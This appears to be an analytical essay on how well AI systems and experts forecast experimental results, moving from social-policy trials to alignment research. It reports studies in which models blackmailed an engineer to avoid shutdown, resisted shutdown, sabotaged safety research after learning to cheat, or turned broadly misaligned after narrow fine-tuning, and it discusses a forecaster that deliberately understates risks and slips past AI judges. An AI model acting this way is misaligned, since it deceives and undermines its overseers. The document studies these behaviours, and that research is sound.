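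### Who uses such forecasts

There seems to be no public record of a government or funder using AI forecasts of treatment effects to decide what to fund or launch. Some may do so privately, and individual officials have surely asked a chatbot whether a policy would work.

The nearest government use is Policy Atlas, an AI system built by the British charity Nesta that finds and summarises existing research from around the world. *What are the most impactful use cases for AI in policymaking?* (Policy Atlas and Kanders, 2026) reports that 40 people at the Department of Health and Social Care have taken part in pilots on live policy questions. Officials still have to work out what past studies imply for the new policy, and Vivalt's figures on how badly results carry over suggest that this is the hard part.

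Research funders use AI mainly to sort applications. The handbook *Funding by Algorithm* describes a Swiss funder that uses machine learning to match proposals with reviewers and a Spanish foundation that uses AI to score proposals before review. Stanford Impact Labs' *Responsible AI to Accelerate Research Funding* describes a test that compared how closely AI and human rankings of proposals matched the organisation's past decisions, which an AI could pass by repeating the organisation's mistakes.

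One company, FutureSearch, sells forecasts to donors. Its *Forecasting the outcomes of philanthropic grants* reports how likely its system thought 18 AI-safety projects were to influence an outside organisation, at three levels of funding each. The forecasts cost $57 in total. The company names no donor who has acted on them, and the outcomes will not be known until the end of 2028. It also gave three of the questions to a general-purpose AI agent. For one project, the agent estimated a 28% chance of success without the donation, compared with 11% from FutureSearch's system. A donor could hardly tell from the written reasons which estimate was more accurate.

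Opportunity Capital, an organisation that Chetty leads, comes closest to investing based on such predictions. It invests in job-training programmes using the methods of Chetty and colleagues, who use tax records covering the whole American adult population to predict what participants would have earned without the training. They subtract this prediction from actual earnings to estimate the effect. This works only after people have taken the course, so it can't forecast the effect of a new programme. Chetty and colleagues expected their estimates to have some bias, and used 37 randomized trials to find out how large it usually was. The typical error was about as small as that of the trials themselves. They can now calculate a margin of error that allows for this bias, even for programmes that have never had a trial.

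A funder could check AI forecasts in the same way, by picking some of its programmes at random for a trial, including ones with high-confidence forecasts. If one forecast in twelve is badly off, ten such trials have a 58% chance of including at least one bad forecast, and thirty have a 93% chance.

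## Relying on AI forecasts in alignment research

Alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. In many experiments, researchers give one copy of a model extra training, called fine-tuning, and compare its behaviour with that of an untouched copy. They also have to guess at results when they choose experiments, pick a training method that should work in situations it doesn't cover, or decide whether a safety result will hold in stronger models.

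Language models already help with the first of these guesses. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) describes a model trained to read an alignment proposal and plan the best first experiment on a budget of $30,000 a month. Claude Opus 4.5, acting as an expert critic, scored each plan from 0 to 100, where 50 represented the work of a median alignment researcher. The critic judges each plan before anyone runs it, so its score is partly a forecast.

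In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026), both researchers and ten AI models often failed to predict the results of six AI safety experiments, even though the forecasters included the person running each experiment.

### Which of two ideas works better

*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known comparison of how well models and experts predict AI research results. It used pairs of competing methods from conference papers, such as two ways of getting a chatbot to break its safety rules. Forecasters read a summary of each method, without results, and predicted which had done better on most of the paper's tests.

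The test set had 1,585 pairs, each with at least one method published after the training cutoff of GPT-4.1, the main model. Wen and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on the outcomes of 6,000 other pairs and added a tool that found and summarised related papers. They recruited 25 specialists in language processing, five for each of five topics, including alignment. The specialists spent about nine minutes on each answer.

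| Forecaster | Pairs | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Majority of five specialists | 45 | 48.9% |
| Best specialist on each topic | 45 | 60.0% |
| Fine-tuned system | 45 | 64.4% |
| Fine-tuned system | 1,585 | 77.0% |
| GPT-4.1 with related papers, no fine-tuning | 1,585 | About 52% |
| Fine-tuned system, unpublished ideas | 33 | 63.6% |

The system beat the specialists by 29 pairs to 22, a gap that chance could easily produce. The 60% for the best specialists is generous, because Wen and colleagues picked them after seeing who had scored highest. The result for unpublished ideas rules out leakage, but it is also imprecise, since someone guessing would do that well about one time in twelve. The 77% is much more reliable, but no specialists answered those questions.

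Wen and colleagues are too harsh in concluding that models without fine-tuning do no better than guessing. They asked each question twice, with the two ideas in opposite order, and counted an answer as correct only if the model chose the right idea both times. A model that guessed at random each time would score 25%, so a score of 52% without fine-tuning reflects some knowledge. Fine-tuning still improved accuracy a great deal, but only when the training data contained just the outcomes. Accuracy stayed below 50% when the data also included GPT-4.1's own written reasoning.

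The fine-tuned system was less accurate when results went against its possible biases. Wen and colleagues identified 289 features that the system might favour in an idea, such as being more specialised. On average, it was right 81% of the time when the winning idea had more of the feature and 69% of the time when the winning idea had less. Critics of AI forecasting would expect this kind of gap, though 69% is still well above guessing.

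Later work confirms that learning from outcomes helps. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026), small fine-tuned models matched or beat leading general ones. But general models have improved too. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (Bansal, Pareja and colleagues, 2026), three models proposed changes to programs for eight data-science competitions, and five models predicted how each change would affect the score. Over 269 changes, the best forecaster, Claude Opus 5.5, got the direction right 82% of the time with no special training, and its predictions shared about half their variance with the results (R² = 0.49).

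Bansal and colleagues report that all five models underestimated the size of the changes. When a change had improved the score by 2 SD, Opus 5.5 had predicted about 1.2 SD. But a researcher who has only the forecast needs the opposite calculation, which is how much improvement to expect from a given prediction. That slope equals R² divided by the published one:

> 0.49 / 0.61 ≈ 0.80

Each additional 1 SD of improvement that Opus 5.5 predicted therefore corresponded to about 0.8 SD of actual improvement. For the other four models, the figure was about 0.6 to 0.7 SD. On this reading, the models' forecasts were too large, as forecasts of social trials usually are, so a researcher should scale them down.

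A model can also choose experiments well without predicting each result precisely, because it learns as it goes. In *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), models and 24 human experts directed AI research on eight tasks, while the same coding agent ran everyone's experiments. Opus 5.5 matched the score of the best expert on each task with less than half the computing time (a ratio of 2.3, with a margin of error from 1.15 to 4.37). However, Jaffe and Sherburn chose tasks with quick feedback, which many alignment questions lack.

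### Emergent misalignment

In February 2025, a team that included Owain Evans of TruthfulAI published a result that few alignment researchers had expected. The team fine-tuned GPT-4o on examples in which an apparent beginner asks for simple code and gets code with a security hole that the reply doesn't mention. When asked about other subjects, the model often answered normally, but sometimes it said that AIs should enslave humans, gave dangerous advice or praised Nazis. The team called this emergent misalignment, because training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour had made the model behave badly more broadly.

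In *Emergent Misalignment*, a talk given two months later, Owain Evans (2025) describes the checks. Fine-tuning produced practically no misalignment when the code was secure, or when it was insecure but the user had asked for it and given a reason. A model trained to accept harmful requests behaved quite differently from the misaligned model, which still refused most of them. The insecure code itself therefore seems to matter less than the deception of giving it to a user who doesn't know it is insecure. The team also produced misalignment by fine-tuning on lists of numbers, including some such as 666, written by a model that had been told to be evil.

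Evans offers a tentative explanation. A malicious assistant is more likely than a helpful one to write secretly insecure code, so each training step makes the model slightly more like a malicious assistant. The model could instead learn to be malicious only when writing code, but nothing in the training data rewards it for staying helpful elsewhere.

Before publishing, the team asked other researchers what they expected. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*, Evans says that the team ran "a little survey" without revealing that it already had a surprising result, and that people did not expect the finding. He also knows of no theory that had predicted it. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, by a different group, says the survey showed that experts found the result "highly unexpected".

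The survey protects against hindsight bias, so we have better evidence that emergent misalignment was counterintuitive to experts than we have for most findings in the field. But the survey was small, and neither account gives the forecasts as numbers, so we can't tell how far off the researchers were or whether a few of them predicted the result, as some economists did with the lost wallets.

Emergent misalignment was a surprising result, but later evidence has supported it. Evans describes a more realistic experiment in which Anthropic let a model learn to cheat on coding tasks during otherwise standard training. The model became misaligned more broadly, and when researchers used it on a real codebase, it tried to sabotage their safety research. Training on insecure code had a stronger effect on GPT-4.1 than on GPT-4o, and a much weaker effect on less capable models. A team that tested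 only weak models might have concluded that there was little to worry about.

Nobody seems to have recorded an AI forecast of emergent misalignment in advance. Asking a current model would be pointless, because its training data covers the finding extensively. GPT-4.1 could still be tested, because its training data ends in mid-2024, but its answer would be weak evidence about how well today's models forecast.

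### Predicting side effects of training

New examples avoid leakage. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated search for small sets of training data that look ordinary but change a model's behaviour in unrelated situations. The search found 6,575 such sets for eight behaviours, including threatening the user, resisting shutdown and talking as if it were the nineteenth century.

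Machine-learning researchers saw 64 of the sets and chose which of the eight behaviours each would cause. The analysis covers the 21 researchers who passed an attention check. GPT-5.6 Sol answered the same questions. Many sets caused several behaviours, so there are two ways to mark the answers.

| Forecaster | Named any behaviour the data caused | Named the behaviour the search had aimed for |
|---|---|---|
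| Guessing | 50% | 12.5% |
| Always answering "resists shutdown" | 67% | 12.5% |
| Machine-learning researchers | 63% | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 86% | 57% |

The first column overstates the model's skill. When GPT-5.6 Sol missed the intended behaviour, it usually answered "resists shutdown", which was true of two thirds of the sets. Anyone who gave that answer every time would have beaten the researchers. The second column removes this advantage, and the model still leads by 36 percentage points.

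This is probably the closest test yet of whether AI can anticipate surprising alignment results better than experts, and the AI did clearly better. The search favoured data whose effects a weaker AI judge had failed to predict, which should have made the task harder for a model. However, the researchers typically spent under three minutes on each set and answered alone, so the test doesn't show how well experts would have done if they took more time and pooled their answers. People and models tended to find the same sets hard. The researchers scored 24 points above chance on the sets that AI models found easiest to predict, but only 5 points above on those the models found hardest.

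Picking the most likely of eight behaviours is a ranking task, but a developer about to train a model usually wants to know whether a particular failure will appear at all. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked more than 5,000 such questions, for example whether a certain training set would make a certain model noticeably more deceptive. They tested forecasters on the five most capable of their 17 models and on training data that the forecasting system had not seen.

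They scored the forecasts by AUROC, the probability that a forecaster gives a higher risk to a case where the failure appeared than to one where it didn't. Guessing scores 0.5. Leading models that answered directly scored between 0.48 and 0.65. Chen and colleagues scored 0.80 with a system in which one AI model reads the data and reports on it, and another rates how strongly and broadly the data pushes towards bad behaviour. A simple formula combines these ratings with the failure's frequency in earlier experiments and the target model's behaviour before training.

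GPT-5.6 Sol did well in the first study but was right only 49% of the time in the second, on a version of the test where half the cases were failures. The two studies differ in many ways, but one likely reason is that the model, like forecasters of social trials, is better at ranking effects than at judging their size. Given the same ratings and frequencies as the system, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.785, though its stated probabilities were much less accurate. It seems to have had more trouble judging how common each failure was than reading the data. No human experts took this test.

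### Training on copies of the test

A result in *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) shows why a developer needs to forecast how a training method will generalise. Anthropic had placed models in fictional dilemmas where they could, for example, blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down, and Claude sometimes did. The obvious remedy was to write thousands of similar dilemmas and train Claude on examples of declining the unethical option.

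| Training for Claude Sonnet 4 | Misaligned actions on the test |
|---|---|
| None of the below | 22% |
| About 10,000 good responses to similar dilemmas | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with responses that reason about ethics | About 3% |
| The same, with nearly three times as much data | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma themselves | About 1% or less |

The advice data contained 3 million tokens (words or parts of words), compared with about 85 million for the largest set of similar dilemmas. On a separate automated audit covering many kinds of misbehaviour, the model trained on advice did best overall. Kutasov and colleagues conclude that training on close copies of the test, by contrast, did not reduce misalignment on such audits. A developer who looked only at the original test would have thought both methods had solved the problem.

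Kutasov and colleagues call several of these results surprising, but they report no forecasts from before the experiments, so the only evidence of their surprise is their own recollection. Other researchers might have predicted some of the results. Teachers know that pupils who drill on past papers can pass an exam without learning the subject, and the failure to carry over here looks similar. It would have been harder to guess that the copies would help so little even on the test they resembled, or that a small set of advice conversations would do better. The team did expect documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave, to help. Training on these documents and stories about well-behaved AIs cut blackmail from 65% to 19% in one experiment. That expectation was not on record beforehand either, so neither it nor the surprises can be used to measure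 how well experts forecast.

An ordinary company can also fail to foresee the effects of its training data. According to Ye and colleagues, Anthropic found only after Claude Opus 4.7 was in use that a set of business-skills data had made the model more dishonest.

### What carries over from social trials

The methods for judging forecasts carry over to alignment research almost unchanged. Researchers can record predictions before an experiment, count false alarms and check whether the AI or the experts were closer when they disagreed. Alignment research differs in what there is to forecast and how soon anyone learns the answer.

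Forecasters in alignment research have fewer past results to learn from than economists, who can draw on decades of trials. The earlier studies that Ye and colleagues list had produced only 90 sets of training data with surprising side effects. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, measured how much such records matter in ordinary AI research. The average rank correlation between Claude Opus 5's predictions and the results rose from 0.51 to 0.77 when the model had records of past experiments in the same setting. Among 13 models tested in one setting, the weakest with records predicted better than the strongest without them. Letting a model reason for much longer barely helped.

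If the same is true of alignment, a lack of data may limit forecasts more than a lack of intelligence. Researchers can partly fix this because, unlike economists, they can generate new results automatically. But results from one setting can mislead in another. In the study by Wang and colleagues, a simple method that averaged similar past experiments predicted that a change to the training algorithm would help a system that already used a version of that change. The change made the system worse, as the language model had predicted without seeing any records of past experiments.

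The subjects of alignment experiments also change much faster than people do. A household in Mozambique probably responds to a home visit much as it did a few years ago, while a developer may replace its model within months. Newer tools made METR's result on programmers outdated in the same way. Two models can even respond differently to the same training. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) gave two models identical alignment fine-tuning, and the models adopted different values because they had earlier been trained on different documents about how they should behave.

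Ye and colleagues give a rough idea of how often results hold on a different model. They found their training sets using a model with 1.7 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), then tested them on five others. About 82% of the sets had the same kind of effect on a model eight times larger, and 72% did on all five. Only 53% of the sets whose effects every AI auditor had failed to predict carried over to all five models, compared with 84% of those the auditors had predicted. Surprising results in alignment are therefore worth testing again on a new model, even when the first experiment was sound.

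Another experiment is often affordable in alignment research because fine-tuning a small model costs far less than sending workers to thousands of households. This strengthens the case for running the experiment rather than relying on a forecast, and makes the forecast mainly useful for deciding what to run first. Bansal and colleagues show that, if predictions and results follow bell curves, a model's top-ranked idea delivers on average √R² of the gain from the best idea. That is 70% for Opus 5.5 and 36% for the weakest model in their study. These figures don't justify skipping the experiment, but a laboratory with a hundred ideas and time for ten would do much better with the ranking than without it.

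Ranking experiments by expected gain, however, puts those that would produce surprising results last, as it can with social trials. Evans says his team found one surprising effect by accident. They had trained a model to use outdated bird names, and it began to answer as if it lived in the nineteenth century. A laboratory that lets an AI choose its experiments should probably reserve some computing time for experiments the AI considers unpromising.

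Quick experiments also let researchers test forecasters sooner. In *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models* (2025), GPT-5 with web search predicted 79 results from 52 new AI papers before search engines had indexed the papers. Its predictions correlated at 0.78 with the reported scores and missed by an average of 14 points. A fair comparison of AI and experts could therefore take months with alignment experiments on small models, whereas it might take most of a decade with social trials.

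The most important alignment questions are about systems that don't exist yet. A developer might want to know whether today's training methods will keep a model honest once it is more capable than the people checking its work. The developer has to act before anyone can score a forecast on that question. Kutasov and colleagues, who mostly used small and medium-sized models, say they have no systematic evidence of how their methods scale.

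Researchers can at least use experiments on the current model to forecast how the next one will behave, then score the forecast once that model exists. Chen and colleagues imitated this by testing their system only on models stronger than those it had learned from. A good record over several generations of models would be a reason to trust the next forecast, but a much weaker one if the next model differed in some way that none of its predecessors had.

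A forecasting question can resolve incorrectly if the test used to settle it misses the relevant behavior. Evans describes a model trained on recipes in which only the fish dishes contained something poisonous. The model gave sensible advice when asked how to make money quickly, but suggested stealing cargo from ships when asked how to do so in the maritime industry. Any test that never mentioned the sea would have wrongly confirmed a forecast that this model would be safe.

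### Models that forecast models

A language model that forecasts the behaviour of other models may share their flaws because it is similar to them. Kutasov and colleagues met a similar problem when they chose training examples for Claude. They tried selecting responses with a preference model, which scores answers during training, and got worse results than with another AI judge. They think the preference model, like Claude at the time, had a poor sense of how to behave in the dilemmas those examples covered. A forecaster with the same weakness could miss problems in the training data.

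A more disturbing possibility is that a model would deliberately understate the risks of models like itself. No published study seems to have tested forecasts for this, but it isn't far-fetched, since a model that had learned to cheat went on to sabotage safety research. It would also be easy to mislead people with forecasts, because honest forecasters are often wrong too.

The limited evidence available concerns milder forms of bias and is fairly reassuring. Bansal and colleagues checked whether models were too optimistic about their own ideas. On average, a model's forecasts for its own ideas were only 0.01 SD more favourable than other models' forecasts for them (margin of error −0.06 to +0.08). But the forecasts were of scores in data-science competitions, where optimism would not affect how people treat the model. Chen and colleagues had models predict how training would change them,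 and the models did slightly worse than chance. This suggests that models have little special insight into the effects of their own training, though these models were also weaker than the other forecasters.

The main reply to both worries is that scoring forecasts reveals bias whatever its cause. Suppose a failure appears in 22% of cases, as it did in the tests by Chen and colleagues, but a model's forecasts average only 12%. If the questions were independent, about 100 resolved questions would give an 80% chance of detecting the gap at the usual significance level. Detecting a gap of 5 percentage points would take about 470. Most social trials can't supply that many questions, but experiments on small models can.

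The reply depends on who judges the outcome. In the study by Ye and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.8 judged whether the trained models had shown each behaviour. Using an AI judge is hard to avoid with thousands of training sets. But if the judge and the forecaster miss the same kind of deception, the forecast will score well and the bias will stay hidden. People should therefore check a random sample of the judgements, including cases where the forecaster and the judge agree that nothing is wrong.

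Scores also don't directly measure accuracy on questions that won't resolve in time. A model with a shared blind spot will probably make similar mistakes on both kinds of question, so its record on resolved questions is a useful warning about the others. A model that deliberately distorts its answers could be accurate on the questions someone will check and misleading on the rest. Researchers can make this harder by not revealing which forecasts they will check, but a model can easily recognise that a question about a system several generations away won't be checked soon. Asking models from several developers may help against deliberate distortion by one of them, though less against flaws they share.

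A developer can still use forecasts about future systems to decide what to test. If a model predicts that a training method will fail in the next generation of models, the developer can look for that failure first. If it predicts that the method will keep working, the developer should run the same tests anyway, because a mistaken or dishonest forecaster would give the same answer.
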